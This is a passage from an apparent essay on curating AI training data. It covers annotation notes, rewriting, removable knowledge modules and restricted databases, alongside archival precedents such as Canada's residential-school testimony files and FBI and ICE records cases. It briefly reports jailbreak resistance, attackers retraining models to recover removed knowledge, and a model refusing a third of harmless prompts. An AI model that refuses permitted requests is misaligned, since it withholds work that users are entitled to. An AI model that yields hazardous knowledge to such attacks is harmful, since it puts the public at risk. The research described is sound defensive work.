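Maini and colleagues gave whoever runs the model control over how the label is used. They inserted a warning marker at random positions in harmful text, enough to fill 5 percent of it. When the model writes, a search procedure called SafeBeam keeps several possible continuations, checks how likely the marker is to come next in each, and discards the half where it is most likely. Sam and colleagues found that SafeBeam worked best when the markers were in the training data from the beginning, although the model then refused slightly more harmless requests. But someone who downloads the model can generate text without SafeBeam.

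### Notes that leave the text intact

Contextual description gives the reasons for a judgment, which a label leaves out. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) tried something similar in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*. They had another model write short notes on 51.4 million documents, about a tenth of their corpus, including every document that a classifier had scored as harmful and a random set of harmless ones. Each note was a first-person reaction to the text, averaging 53 tokens, and cited articles from a written statement of values. The researchers inserted the note at a random point in the document and left the original words unchanged. Writing all the notes took about 13,000 processor-hours.

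They then trained models of 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. One model received the notes throughout pretraining, one only near the end, and one not at all. They trained a fourth on data with the harmful documents filtered out. Both annotated models resisted attempts to trick them into harmful answers better than the filtered one. The model that had the notes throughout also followed the statement of values more closely, and it chose the risky option less often in moral dilemmas unlike anything in the notes. On those dilemmas it beat the model without notes by 18 points. With 1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, the gap was only 2 points, so small experiments may miss the benefit.

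This is the most direct evidence here that annotation can be better than removal. But all the models got the same post-training, which Minder and colleagues had written in the same voice as the notes. The advantage on the dilemmas depended on that match, although the other two depended on it much less. The resistance to trickery also largely disappeared when the researchers suppressed the internal pattern that drives refusals.

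Unlike archival description, the notes are written in the first person, and this difference seems to matter. When the researchers rewrote them in the third person, the model followed the statement of values little better than one trained without notes. Neutral summaries did no better. The first-person notes may therefore work because they show the model a character to imitate, rather than because they explain the document.

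The notes also contain little provenance. The model that wrote each note had only the text before the insertion point, so it could not look up who wrote the document or what happened next. An archivist describing the Duluth postcard would name the victims and the people who sold the card. A note written this way could condemn the killings but name only people mentioned in the text above it.

### Rewriting harmful text

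Some developers change the text itself. Maini and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter model to rewrite web pages from the middle of their harm scale in a dozen formats, such as podcasts and classroom lectures. They instructed the model to preserve the facts and explain why the subject was sensitive. This produced 100 billion tokens of new text. They turned pages that scored 4 or 5 into conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, and turned those conversations into moral lessons.

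They added one kind of text at a time to the training data. After safety training, all the models they compared complied with almost no harmful requests, and differences appeared only after further training on mathematics. The table gives compliance after that step, and scores on general benchmarks and a factual trivia test.

| Pretraining text | Harmful requests answered | Average benchmark score | Trivia score |
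|---|---|---|---|
| All pages, unaltered | 38.8% | 42.8% | 35.2% |
| Only pages that scored 0 | 43.8% | 42.7% | 34.6% |
| Plus rewritten pages | 33.6% | 43.5% | 33.0% |
| Plus refusal conversations | 25.1% | – | – |
| Plus moral lessons | 20.0% | 42.9% | 33.3% |
| Plus warning markers, with SafeBeam | 8.4% | – | – |

Rewriting alone accounts for about 10 of the 35 points between the worst result and the best. The refusals and moral lessons, which are newly written rather than adapted from the original pages, add nearly 14 more. The trivia score fell slightly when the rewritten pages were added. The drop is too small to prove that rewriting loses facts, but it doesn't support the claim that the facts survive.

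Rewriting can remove historical facts, as the Duluth postcard example shows. Maini and colleagues print the opening of the rewritten version, in which a child asks a parent about an old picture of people "hanging from trees." The opening omits Duluth, the year 1920, the fact that the victims were Black, and the souvenir trade. The original page doesn't mention trees, and the mob actually hanged the three men from a light pole. The parent explains that lynching is "often connected to racism and a lack of understanding." The conversation continues beyond the printed lines, so some of the missing facts may appear later.

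By archival standards, the dialogue falsifies the record. Readers cannot tell from it who wrote the original caption, and anyone who used it as a source would get a detail wrong. Those standards are less obviously right for a training corpus, which, like a children's history book, is not a record. Nobody objects when the author of such a book changes the wording of the sources. Rewriting for a corpus is likewise acceptable if the new text is accurate, the developer marks it as new, and the original remains available. The dialogue fails the first condition because it gets a detail wrong.

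Rewriting more faithfully creates a different problem. In *Detoxification for LLM*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to remove the toxicity from a collection of hateful statements while preserving their meaning. They trained a small model on the hateful text. When a larger model rewrote a statement, the method suppressed the words to which the small model gave the highest probability relative to the larger one. They produced several versions of each statement and chose among them by a combined score for low toxicity and closeness to the original.

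After further training on the rewritten statements, the probability that GPT2-XL, an older model, would produce at least one toxic continuation in 25 fell from 0.42 to 0.18. This was fine-tuning of a finished model, so it does not show what would happen in pretraining. The same classifier also chose the rewrites and graded the results. A rewrite that preserves the meaning of a racist claim is still racist, and its polite wording makes it harder for a moderator or a classifier to catch. Trhlik and colleagues found that rewriting toxic sentences did surprisingly little to reduce bias, which is consistent with this worry.

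Rewriting also depends on choosing the right pages. Minder and colleagues had a much stronger model check 975 documents that a classifier released by Maini's group had given its highest harm score. The stronger model agreed with that score for 2.7 percent of the documents and judged 61 percent benign. Documents typically misclassified as harmful included source code, spam and chemical safety data sheets. The audit covered a different corpus, and Maini's group had combined this type of classifier with a second one, so their own error rate is unknown. Still, turning a safety data sheet into a refusal would teach the model to withhold safety advice.

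The finished model shows some sign of being too cautious, since it refused 33.2 percent of harmless prompts in a test by Minder and colleagues. When they replaced the original post-training with their own, the figure fell to 17.3 percent, so the rewritten text was probably not the main cause. However, the model then became easier to trick into harmful answers.

### Putting dangerous knowledge in a removable module

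Labels and rewriting suit abusive text better than methods for making weapons, because a correct method is dangerous however it is worded. The closed file is the archival measure to imitate for dangerous knowledge. Researchers have tried to do this with gradient routing, which controls which parts of a model learn from which text. Training adjusts a model's parameters to improve its predictions, and gradient routing blocks some of those adjustments depending on the subject of the text.

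In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) tried this on a model of 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. They reserved a small part of the model for biology, let biology articles adjust only that part, and set that part to zero after training. At any given level of general ability, the model did worse on biology than one trained on filtered text. The method needed about 6 percent more computation to reach the same general ability. Restoring the lost biology took 92 million tokens of biology text, compared with 85 million for a model trained without biology articles and 13 million for one from which the researchers had tried to erase biology after training.

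Roland and colleagues extended the idea to several subjects at once in a method called GRAM, short for gradient-routed auxiliary modules. AE Studio, a research company, developed it in collaboration with Anthropic. Each layer of an ordinary language model contains a block of artificial neurons that transforms the data passing through. GRAM adds a small extra block, or module, for each restricted subject, so the layer computes

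output = E₁(h) + m₂E₂(h) + m₃E₃(h) + … ,

where h is the input, E₁ is the main block and the other E's are the modules. Each m is 1 if its module is on and 0 if it is off. Suppose that E₂ is the virology module. With m₂ = 1, the model uses general and virological knowledge together. With m₂ = 0, the second term vanishes and the model has to manage with what the main block learned.

This works only if virology knowledge ends up in E₂, the virology module. When the model trains on a virology paper, it uses both the main block and the module to predict the text. The program always adjusts the module, but in the main experiment it adjusted the rest of the model only half the time. On general text, the program always adjusts the main block and occasionally switches on a random module so that the model learns to work with or without it. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*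 describes the method more simply, with the general part frozen whenever the model trains on restricted text.

Roland and colleagues first tested GRAM on children's stories sorted by topic, using a model of 26 million parameters. They scored each model on a topic by how far through training an ordinary model was when it predicted that topic equally well. With the module for stories about deadlines turned off, the GRAM model scored 61 percent on those stories. A model that had never trained on them scored 65 percent. Both scores are well above zero because stories about deadlines use mostly the same language as other stories.

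A more realistic test used a model with 800 million parameters, trained on 16 billion tokens of web pages, code and scientific papers. The four restricted subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp (a little-used programming language that stood in for specialized code), with about 40 million tokens each. Switching off a subject's module removed that subject about as well as filtering did, and general ability stayed close to that of a model trained on everything. Because each of the four modules can be on or off, one training run gives 16 combinations, whereas a developer using filters would have to train a separate model for each.

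GRAM's biggest advantage appeared when the researchers labeled only half of the training text. With its modules off, the GRAM model then predicted the restricted subjects only as well as the ordinary model had at 60 percent of its training, while the filtered model did as well as the ordinary model had at 85 percent. The researchers think this is probably because a module that has specialized in virology also absorbs most of what the model learns from unlabeled virology papers. In an archive, by contrast, staff usually have to sort papers before they can restrict them.

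The results held at every size the researchers tried, up to 5 billion parameters, though Roland and colleagues note that bigger models were still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms. They tested deliberate retraining with only about half a million tokens per subject, while O'Brien and colleagues used 300 million to attack their own filtered biology models. An attacker with that much text might recover much more of the removed knowledge.

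Anthropic has not applied GRAM to any Claude model and is not sure it ever will. Nobody has tested it at the scale of the best current models, and the experiments measured how well the models predicted text, not whether they could help with a task. Some dangerous knowledge may also be too mixed up with general knowledge for any method to separate them. Roland and colleagues also don't know how post-training affects the separation. Every commercial assistant goes through post-training, and if that process spread knowledge of virology into the main block, switching off the module would remove less than the developer thought.

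Unlike filtering, a module lets the developer restore access later, as an archivist can with a closed file. If a vaccine made a pathogen much less dangerous, a company could switch virology on for everyone without training a new model. But an archivist can close a single folder, while a module covers a whole field. A hospital that needed help with influenza would have to apply for access to all of virology, and could then also use the module for questions that had nothing to do with influenza.

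The resemblance also lasts only while the developer controls the model's parameters. Someone who steals the full model can switch on every module. A developer who releases the weights can delete the restricted modules first, as Roland and colleagues suggest, but this removes the knowledge for users of the public copy instead of restricting it. The developer still has the complete version for vetted laboratories, which is better than having destroyed the only copy.

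### Keeping the knowledge outside the model

To create the closest equivalent of a supervised reading room, a developer filters the restricted papers out of the training corpus and stores them in a separate database. When someone asks a question, the system checks whether the user has permission to see the relevant paper. If so, it copies passages into the model's prompt and logs the request. The model uses the passages for that conversation, and its parameters don't change. This approach needs no new kind of training.

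O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did well on questions about biology papers when the prompt included the abstract, which suggests that this can work. But an abstract is a summary written for easy reading, and it contained the answers. A model that had never learned virology might struggle with a full methods section, or fail to connect two papers that a specialist would read together. A vaccine laboratory would run into these problems sooner than a student would.

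In other respects the database follows archival practice more closely than the module does. It can restrict one paper without restricting a field, end permission on a set date, and keep the author, journal and year attached to the text. To match SecureLab, the developer would also have to check what the model writes before the user sees it. None of this helps if the paper is free on the journal's website and the model can search the web, so the database makes most sense for material that isn't public.

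### What to do with the three documents

The victim's essay should go into the corpus unaltered. A classifier would probably label it toxic by mistake, because classifiers often confuse quoting a slur with using one. A model trained with that label and prompted for non-toxic text would then avoid writing about abuse the way victims do. The essay is valuable because the person who was abused wrote it, and rewriting would remove that value. If the essay gives a home address or names a classmate who only watched, the curator can black out those details, as the Stasi archive does, but should keep the slur. The essay doesn't need a note explaining that the abuse was wrong, because the author has already explained it.

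The abusive thread, unlike the essay, needs added context. For a commercial assistant that will go through preference training, the curator could keep a sample of such threads whole, replies included, and add first-person notes like those of Minder and colleagues. Li and colleagues found evidence that some abuse in the training data can make a model easier to steer away from abuse, which supports keeping a sample but not every thread in the crawl. A polite rewrite would be the worst choice, since a moderator's tool could not learn from it what abuse looks like. If the developer plans to publish the weights without post-training, the curator should remove the thread, because some people who download the model will not use the labels.

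The choice for the technical paper depends on who controls the finished model. A company that runs the model on its own servers can cut the dangerous paragraph from the corpus, leave a placeholder, and keep the full paper in a restricted database for vetted laboratories. The database adds little if the paper is already free online, but the cut still prevents the model from explaining the method from memory. A virology module might serve those laboratories better, once somebody has shown that it survives post-training in a large model. A developer releasing open weights should make the same cut, or exclude the whole paper if the classifier can't find the paragraph reliably. Neither developer should rewrite the paragraph the way Maini and colleagues rewrote sensitive pages, because their instructions were to preserve the facts, which are what make this paragraph dangerous.

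## Giving affected people a say

The advice to put the victim's essay into the corpus unaltered leaves out the victim's own wishes. The victim might be glad for a model to learn from the essay or might want everyone to forget it, but corpus builders rarely ask. Archivists have tried several ways of asking, and in Canada a dispute over testimony about child abuse reached the Supreme Court.

### Who sets the criteria in a community archive

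The archival scholar Ciaran Trace, quoted in slides that the International Council on Archives posted online (ICA, 2023), thinks value is subjective and archivists can at best be open about how they choose. Participatory appraisal goes further by giving a community a part in the decisions of an archive that someone else runs. It differs from a community archive, which a group runs itself to document its own life.

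In *Participatory Appraisal and Arrangement for Multicultural Archival Collections* (2007), Shilton and Srinivasan complained that archives hold plenty of material about marginalized communities but little from them. They argued that the people who create a community's records are the experts on what those records are worth. For example, curators at the Portland Museum of Art asked Tlingit people to help describe objects in its Northwest Coast collection, expecting to hear about the objects' origins and uses. The Tlingit treated the objects as records, each a reminder of a history that the museum's displays had never mentioned and that a curator working alone would not have known to appraise.

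Shilton and Srinivasan planned to test their method on an online archive for South Asians in Los Angeles. Members would decide what to contribute, and the researchers would not define what counted as a record. Community members would then take turns leading focus groups, which would look at the material and agree on who had created each item and how the items were connected. Later contributors could revise the scheme.

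The groups had to reach consensus only on how to arrange the collection, since anyone could add to it. Filtering is harder, because a decision to leave a text out also binds the people who wanted it in. Shilton and Srinivasan admitted that members do not always agree, but gave no rule for a group that stays divided. They also acknowledged that the work takes a lot of time from staff and community members, and that most archives lack the resources for their method.

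Michelle Caswell, who objected to turning collections into data, sees community archives as a remedy for harmful habits in mainstream ones. Caswell co-founded the South Asian American Digital Archive (SAADA). SAADA's *Archiving the Arts Final Report* describes a three-year study with researchers at UCLA, which included a survey of 113 arts organizations centered on people of color. The researchers asked what expertise and resources these organizations needed to look after their own records, rather than what an outside archive should collect from them. A Canadian literature review from Archives2026 (2019) calls for Indigenous people to take part in governing archives. An archive can less easily ignore people who help govern it than people it only consults.

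### Testimony from Canada's residential schools

From the 1860s to the 1990s, Canada required more than 150,000 First Nations, Inuit and Métis children to attend residential schools, which religious organizations ran and the government funded. Thousands of the children suffered physical, emotional or sexual abuse. A 2006 settlement created the Independent Assessment Process, through which survivors of serious abuse could claim compensation. They described their experiences in writing and, if the claim did not settle early, at a private hearing. By June 2014 there were 37,716 claims.

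The same settlement set up a Truth and Reconciliation Commission to preserve the history of the schools, but it did not say clearly what should happen to the claim files. The Supreme Court of Canada's *Canada (A.G.) v. Fontaine* (2017) describes the two sides. The federal government, the commission and the archive that took over its records, the National Centre for Truth and Reconciliation (NCTR), wanted to keep the files. They argued that these were government records, which nobody could destroy without the national archivist's consent. The Chief Adjudicator, who oversaw the hearings, and a group of independent lawyers wanted the files destroyed after a period in which claimants could save their own. So did both the Assembly of First Nations (AFN), which is the national body of First Nations chiefs, and several Catholic organizations, which were among the church bodies that had run the schools.

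The NCTR argued that destruction would deprive later generations of knowledge they needed to heal, and that people were judging the risks of disclosure while the wounds were still raw. Larry Philip Fontaine, the first-named plaintiff in the settlement, gave evidence in favor of destruction. About 32 percent of the claims included allegations that one pupil had abused another, often someone from the same community. Fontaine warned that descendants would eventually learn the names even if an archive sealed the files for a hundred years. Another claimant came from a place so small that people could recognize her without her name.

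The seven judges unanimously upheld a lower court's order to keep the files for 15 years and then destroy them, except where a claimant chose to preserve them. They accepted that the process could not have worked without a promise of confidentiality, and they refused to "conscript the stories of survivors" for public education. They admitted that no solution was perfect, since some claimants had died before anyone could offer them the choice. But they thought destroying records some people would have kept was "a lesser injustice" than disclosing records most people had expected to stay private.

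The judgment is weaker support for destroying records in general than it may seem. The judges were interpreting an agreement, and they said that the NCTR's argument about future healing, right or wrong, had no bearing on that. One judge in the lower court had also dissented, arguing that officials could not promise claimants an exemption from the law on government records.

Walker (2026), in *Resolution calls for AFN to reverse position in IAP court case*, reports that the AFN also had a fallback position between destruction and disclosure. If the court preserved the files, the AFN wanted them redacted, sealed for at least a century and kept away from the federal government. This would have reduced the risk of disclosure, but it would not have answered Fontaine's point about descendants.

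### What 109 replies can tell anyone

Survivors now have four options, according to the NCTR's *IAP/ADR Records*. They can do nothing, get a copy of their file, deposit the file with the NCTR, or get a copy and deposit the file. A deposit can be open, or restricted so that researchers see the survivor's identity only under strict conditions. Staff remove information that identifies other people before the file goes to the NCTR. Survivors can withdraw later, but they can't take back anything that has already become public.

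These options let survivors disagree without outvoting one another, but they work only if survivors know about them. Experts had recommended community meetings, but in 2018 a judge approved a notice program without them because of concerns about confidentiality. The program relied on a four-month media campaign, a website and information packages for Indigenous communities. *Feds launch new IAP notice program* (Walker, 2026) reports that officials wrote directly to only 34 survivors, all living outside Canada. By late November 2026, 109 of more than 38,000 survivors, about 0.3 percent, had preserved their records.

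Defenders of the default can say this is what we would expect if most survivors want privacy, since they get it without doing anything. Kathleen Keating, an adjudicator interviewed for *Survivors can choose to keep or destroy residential school adjudication records* (Narine, 2019), was reassured that the records of people who did not reply would stay private. However, *Files documenting worst abuses at residential schools to be destroyed* (Schwientek, 2025) reports that some survivors told CBC News they hadn't known they could save their files.

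The number of replies doesn't show how many people chose not to answer and how many never knew they were being asked. If even 1 percent of the roughly 37,900 others would have saved their files, that is about 379 people, more than three times as many as have done so.

Relatives have no say, because the NCTR's *Statement on Survivor Testimony and Independent Assessment Process (IAP) Records* explains that survivors must make the choice on their own behalf. In *Who is protected by the destruction of Indian Residential School records?* (Walker, 2026), Connie Walker, the journalist who has followed the notice program, describes learning only years later that a priest had abused her father at one of the schools. A file could help someone in her position understand a parent, but the parent may have spoken only because the hearing was private.

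A private company is due to destroy the files on September 19, 2027. McLeod (2026), in *Almost too much to contemplate*, reports that the artist Carey Newman, who made a work from objects recovered from the schools, hopes for legislation to save the files. The government began a second publicity campaign in November 2026, again without writing to survivors directly.

The AFN may also change its position. In 2017 it told the Supreme Court that destroying the files would have a "minimal impact" on the historical record. A draft resolution due before its chiefs between December 6 and 10, 2026, would withdraw its support for destruction and ask for a delay. It would also have independent reviewers search the testimony for information about children who died at the schools. Those children's families have a strong interest in files that belong to other people, and letting each person decide about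 their own file does not protect that interest.

### Consent when the text is already public

The victim's essay differs from a claim file because its author published it. Publishing it for readers does not mean the author agreed to its use in training, nor does it suggest that the author wants a filter to remove it. A developer could offer authors a choice like the one in Canada: keep the text out, include it without their name, or include it as written. Desai and colleagues note that the makers of Dolma accept requests to remove personal information and plan to update the corpus in response. Jo and Gebru also suggest letting contributors mark how sensitive their data is.

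The default matters even more for text that someone gave in confidence, such as a leaked medical file. The argument for exclusion is stronger here than it was in Canada, because a survivor loses little by leaving a file out of a corpus and later changing their mind, but can't easily get it out of a trained model if they regret including it.

Individual consent works badly for the abusive thread. Abusers wrote most of it, so giving each author control would let the abusers withdraw evidence of their abuse. The person they abused may have written only one post, or none. Somebody has to set criteria for such text on behalf of people who did not write it.

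### What language communities decided for ROOTS

BigScience did more than most corpus makers to involve other people. Its researchers came from 60 countries, and language communities suggested websites for part of the ROOTS corpus. Speakers of a language can suggest small local newspapers that a crawler might never reach.

Software still made many of the decisions about individual documents. Desai and colleagues list rules for removing repetitive text, page code and pages written for search engines, along with the limit on flagged words. BigScience also automatically removed email addresses, social media handles and IP addresses.

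Because that limit is a ratio, it excludes fewer long testimonies than C4's single-word rule. If the limit is one flagged word in 100, a 1,500-word essay that quotes three slurs (0.2 percent) stays in the data, but a 60-word comment in which someone reports being called a slur (1.7 percent) is removed. Someone who has received such abuse would probably notice this problem after reading a few examples, but someone who chose the ratio by looking at totals might not.

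The speakers of any large language include both people who use its slurs and people who are targets of them. A developer who wants advice on toxic text therefore needs to recruit advisers for their experience of the harm as well as for their language.

### Setting criteria on a sample

People can set criteria and check the results on a few hundred documents while software applies the criteria to billions. The developer first says what the model is for and asks several organizations, preferably ones that disagree, to nominate paid panelists. Each panel writes down what it would keep, remove or annotate, with examples. Engineers then build or adjust a classifier to follow those instructions, run it, and give the panels a random sample of what it removed to check.

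Suppose three panels of eight people review a sample of 300 removed documents, with one person from each panel reading each document. At three minutes per reading, this takes 45 hours, or just under two hours per person, and costs $2,250 at $50 an hour. The readers record what harm keeping a document might cause and what would be lost by removing it, as the two students did in the 2026 audit of filters and guardrails.

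If at least two of the three readers would have kept 30 of the 300 documents, the estimated share of false removals is 10 percent, with a margin of error of about 3.4 points. That margin is nearly the same whether the filter removed a million documents or a billion, so a large corpus is no reason to leave affected people out of the review. The panels should also publish the documents they disagreed on, because an average would hide disagreements that later panels may settle differently.

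A random sample is a poor way to find rare text. If testimonies make up 1 percent of what the filter removed, a random sample of 300 removed documents will include about three of them. The developer can instead ask survivors to lend, say, 200 testimonies for testing only, and count how many the filter would delete. If it deletes 40, or 20 percent, and the panels have set a limit of 5 percent, the engineers have to change the filter before anyone trains on the corpus. Nobody has to read any abuse for this test. Lent testimonies may be more polished than those on the web, so the error rate on web testimonies could be higher.

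### Burden, spokespeople and capture

Even two hours of reading abuse is a lot to ask of someone who has lived through it, and the groups that suffer the most abuse would get the most requests. Paying panelists is fair but does not make the reading less painful. Developers can reduce the burden by sharing panels' criteria and test sets with one another, by letting panelists stop without losing their fee, and by using the lent testimonies wherever they can replace reading. A group should be free to refuse, and a developer should not treat its refusal as approval of the filter.

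A panel of eight can't represent a people, and a large organization may not be able to either. The AFN's possible change of position shows the risk of treating one statement from one body as the permanent view of 38,000 survivors. Recruiting through several organizations helps, and so does dating each decision and asking again for the next version of the corpus, but neither removes the problem. Engineers who set a threshold alone are also making decisions for these groups, though, and they know less about what the groups want.

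Capture is harder to prevent, because people with something to hide can have good arguments for privacy. In the Canadian case, Catholic organizations argued on appeal that archiving a claimant's file should require their consent as well as the claimant's. The Ontario Court of Appeal rejected this argument because it would have severely weakened claimants' right to tell their own stories. A corpus builder could follow the same principle by letting institutions give evidence about text that accuses them, but not veto its inclusion. Otherwise, a church could have testimony about its schools excluded by describing it as hateful toward its members.

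The developer can also capture the process by choosing agreeable panelists or by dropping the panelists' criteria when benchmark scores fall. Having outsiders nominate the panelists makes it harder to choose agreeable ones. To guard against dropped criteria, the panels need the right to publish their results and to say when the developer overruled them. If a company refuses those terms, the panelists have no real say and are only giving it advice and perhaps a better reputation.

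This procedure works less well for the technical paper about a disease-causing organism. Anyone might be a victim of a biological weapon, so no particular group can speak for the people at risk. Panel members would also learn dangerous methods from reading a sample, so vetted specialists would have to read it instead. The people who would suffer from too broad a filter are easier to find, because they include hospital laboratory staff and patients with the disease. They could ask a filtered model and an unfiltered one their ordinary questions and compare the answers, without seeing any of the removed pages.

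## Recording, defending and reviewing exclusions

The panels and test sets just described cannot check a filter that its developer never mentions. A US federal agency, by contrast, may destroy a record only after describing it to the National Archives and getting permission. In two lawsuits over how the archives gives that permission, judges threw out approvals because nobody had properly explained them.

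### How an agency gets permission to destroy records

Permission usually takes the form of an approved retention schedule. According to the National Archives' *Getting Notifications When Schedules Are Open for Comment* (2021), each proposed schedule describes the records and what the agency wants to do with them, and an appraisal memorandum gives more detail. Anyone then has 45 days to comment. Under the procedure in the National Archives' *Federal Records Management*, archivists consult the agency if necessary and publish a reply that summarizes and answers the comments and lists any changes. Approved schedules go into an online repository, which the National Archives says contains every schedule since 1973. The system is still in use, and a notice from the National Archives (2026) invited comments until July 30, 2026.

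The public gets this opportunity only for records that an agency wants to destroy. Corpus builders, by contrast, usually describe what they included and say little about what they removed.

### The FBI's field-office files

In 1946 the archives allowed the FBI to destroy the closed files of its field offices, on the theory that headquarters in Washington had duplicates. Ruling on the 1979 lawsuit, *American Friends Service Committee v. Webster*, federal judge Harold Greene (1980) found that theory false. Surveillance logs, wiretap records and informants' own words usually stayed in the field offices, and agents sent headquarters only summaries. Agents chose what to forward by what would help the bureau, and nobody had asked them to consider historians or people whose rights the FBI might have violated. The field-office files on a subject were typically four or five times as bulky as those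 in Washington.

Archivists could have discovered this by opening some files. Judge Greene found that none had done so between 1946 and 1976, because J. Edgar Hoover, the FBI's longtime director, did not let outsiders see its files and the archivists thought it futile to ask. Steinwall (1986), in *Appraisal and the FBI Files Case*, reports that archivists did look at a few files in 1945 and 1946, but the FBI had chosen them. In 1978 archivists looked at about 76 more, again selected by FBI staff. Some appraisers testified that they could judge files without seeing any, a claim Judge Greene called "wholly incredible."

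A 1977 schedule for FBI headquarters files listed five general criteria for keeping a file and left clerks to apply them. Judge Greene doubted that clerks would take much care to preserve papers that embarrassed their own agency. Steinwall supports that doubt with a 1966 memo in which an FBI official explained that agents should request permission for illegal break-ins in memos marked "Do Not File."

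A neutral-sounding rule could do similar damage. The archives had let field offices destroy files after ten years if the case never led to a prosecution. The historian Athan Theoharis objected, citing an espionage case in which the Justice Department dropped the charges after learning that the FBI had gathered evidence illegally. A rule that discards unprosecuted cases discards some of the best evidence of misconduct, just as a block list of slurs discards testimony from people who were called those slurs.

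Judge Greene stopped the destruction until the archives produced a proper plan. The CIA's *Records Management* (1980) shows that a colleague sent the decision to the agency's head of records within eleven days, thinking it could matter there too.

On appeal, Wald, Ginsburg and Van Pelt (1983), in *American Friends Service Committee, et al. v. William H. Webster*, agreed with much of the ruling but on narrower grounds. They held that archivists were not legally obliged to inspect files, although inspection would help. But the law did require reasons, and the 1975 and 1976 schedules contained almost none. The longer request ran to about 150 words. In the 1975 schedule, the FBI claimed only that the files no longer had enough value to keep, which repeats part of the legal test without applying it.

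The appeal judges were less critical of the 1977 schedule. They thought its five criteria were specific enough for staff to use, but nobody had explained why 18 classes of file were exempt from the general rules, and nobody had considered records that citizens might need to defend their rights.

A developer could meet this modest standard. The judges required only an explanation of why each kind of raw investigative data could be discarded, not that the FBI keep it. Writing that a filter removed "harmful or low-quality content" falls short of the standard, because it explains about as little as the FBI did in 1975.

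### Reading 18,000 files out of 25 million

After the archives had made little progress for a year, Judge Greene set detailed deadlines, and 17 staff members began appraising the FBI's records in 1981. In *The FBI Records Appraisal*, Bradsher (1988) calls it the most extensive and expensive appraisal federal archivists had carried out. The National Archives and Records Service's *Appraisal of the Records of the Federal Bureau of Investigation* (1981) describes the method and results.

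The FBI had about 25 million case files, which it sorted into 214 classes, mostly by the law that someone might have broken. The archivists first aimed to sample one in every 2,000 files at headquarters. That would have yielded one file or none from many classes, so they took at least 35 from any class with 1,500 files or more and 5 to 20 from smaller ones. They chose the files themselves, and staff from both agencies fetched them together. For each of nearly 18,000 files, an archivist filled in a sheet recording its size, dates, types of document and research potential. Because a random sample would miss most famous cases, the team also wrote to scholars for suggestions and compiled a list of about 4,000 exceptional cases to keep.

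Only 26.5 percent of the files had any research potential, and a file's thickness predicted that potential better than anything else the archivists measured. When they compared field-office and headquarters files on the same cases, the ratings matched in 60 percent of the pairs. Where they differed, the headquarters file tended to rate higher. This partly undercuts historians' claim that the field offices held the richer record, although a rating for a whole file doesn't show whether a wiretap log survives in only one of the two places.

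The archivists decided to keep about 50,000 cubic feet, a sixth of the total, more than half of it from field offices. So the FBI could still eventually destroy most of its files. But the lawsuit had changed which files would survive, and everyone else could now dispute the reasons for the selection.

Even so, a review after the team submitted its plan found 20 substantive errors in the disposal form, and Judge Greene did not accept the schedule until September 1986.

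The National Archives' *Request for Records Disposition Authority* for the team's own papers is a good example of a disposal record. It lists each item's description, dates and volume, and whether it would be kept or destroyed. The minutes, the final report and the database of ratings were kept. The signed lists of which files staff had pulled, including their reasons for substituting one file for another, were marked for destruction. A historian can therefore reanalyze the ratings today but probably can't check the substitutions. Anyone who samples a filter's removals should keep a log of which documents they pulled and why they made any substitutions.

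### Detention records and 25,000 comments

The second case concerned Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which detains people the United States may deport. In October 2015, ICE asked for permission to destroy several classes of detainee records after set periods. The table tracks the six classes at issue in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2021).

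| Records | ICE's first proposal | Change after public comments | Ruling in 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual abuse and assault files | 20 years | 25 years | Approval void |
| Reviews of detainees' deaths | Permanent | One office's set for 20 years, another's permanently | Approval void for the 20-year set |
| Files on detainees held in segregation | 3 years | 7 years | Approval void |
| Records of calls to a complaints and information line | 5 years | 7 years | Approval void |
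| Weekly monitoring reports on facilities | 3 years | – | Approval void |
| Reports of escapes | 7 years | – | Approval stands |

ICE had proposed to keep the death reviews forever. The archives' appraiser recommended against it, arguing that the reviews did not document significant actions by federal officials, and ICE changed its proposal to 20 years. An independent reviewer can value a record less than the agency that made it does, so a developer who appoints an outside reviewer still has to ask for the reviewer's reasons.

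The archives published the proposal in July 2017 and received about 25,000 comments, 23,758 of them through a petition from the American Civil Liberties Union. It lengthened some of the retention periods and published the schedule again in June 2019. In the second round of comments, two professors at Durham University submitted a paper they had based on records of this kind and warned that destroying such records would harm research. The archives responded to such complaints by saying it expected researchers to use the records soon rather than many years later. The final version of the National Archives' *Request for Records Disposition Authority* had eight items, two of them permanent.

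Mehta (2021), in *Order*, canceled the approval for five of the classes and sent them back for further consideration of their research value. Under the archives' policy, staff were supposed to consider who was using such records and try to infer who would use them later. The judge found no sign that anyone had done either, and he considered the reply about timing a conclusion without an explanation. He added that a brief statement would be enough when a record obviously lacked value and nobody disputed that.

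The comments worked because some made specific points that the archives had to answer; their number mattered less. The escape reports lost their protection because the plaintiffs could not point to a single comment about the reports' research value. Public comment therefore protects only material that someone thinks to defend. Detainees are unlikely to read the *Federal Register*, and people don't know when a filter has removed their web pages. A developer who publishes a filter and waits for objections will hear from organizations with lawyers, so developers still need test sets of lent testimonies.

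The ruling required the archives to reconsider but did not save the records permanently. The American Historical Association joined other groups in asking for the withdrawal of related schedules. As a reason for caution, the judge noted that fifty years earlier officials had seen little value in many of the files from the enforcement of the Chinese Exclusion Act, which historians now consider invaluable.

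### What corpus builders disclose

No outside body has to approve a filter, so developers largely decide what to disclose about it. Desai and colleagues credit the makers of The Pile with explaining some of their exclusions, which developers rarely do. Dolma's makers went further in one respect by publishing the code for their filters. Most of their raw material came from public sources such as Common Crawl, so an outsider can run the code and recover much of what the filters removed. Dodge and colleagues audited C4 in a similar way, by comparing it with a version built without its block list.

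Readers can also use code to settle what a written description leaves unclear. *Deep Ignorance*, by O'Brien and colleagues, says that documents containing two or more listed terms went on to the second stage of the filter, but a few lines later it says that documents without "more than two" terms needed no further action. These statements conflict for documents with exactly two terms. The researchers released their filtering code, so a reader can check which statement is right.

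Companies have usually disclosed much less. OpenAI's 2025 model card for gpt-oss, its open-weight model, says the company reused the filters it built for GPT-4o to remove hazardous knowledge about biology, but doesn't give a threshold or the amount removed. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 lists classification among the company's methods of cleaning data, but doesn't explain what the classifiers looked for. Casper and colleagues' complaint about thin disclosure applies to both.

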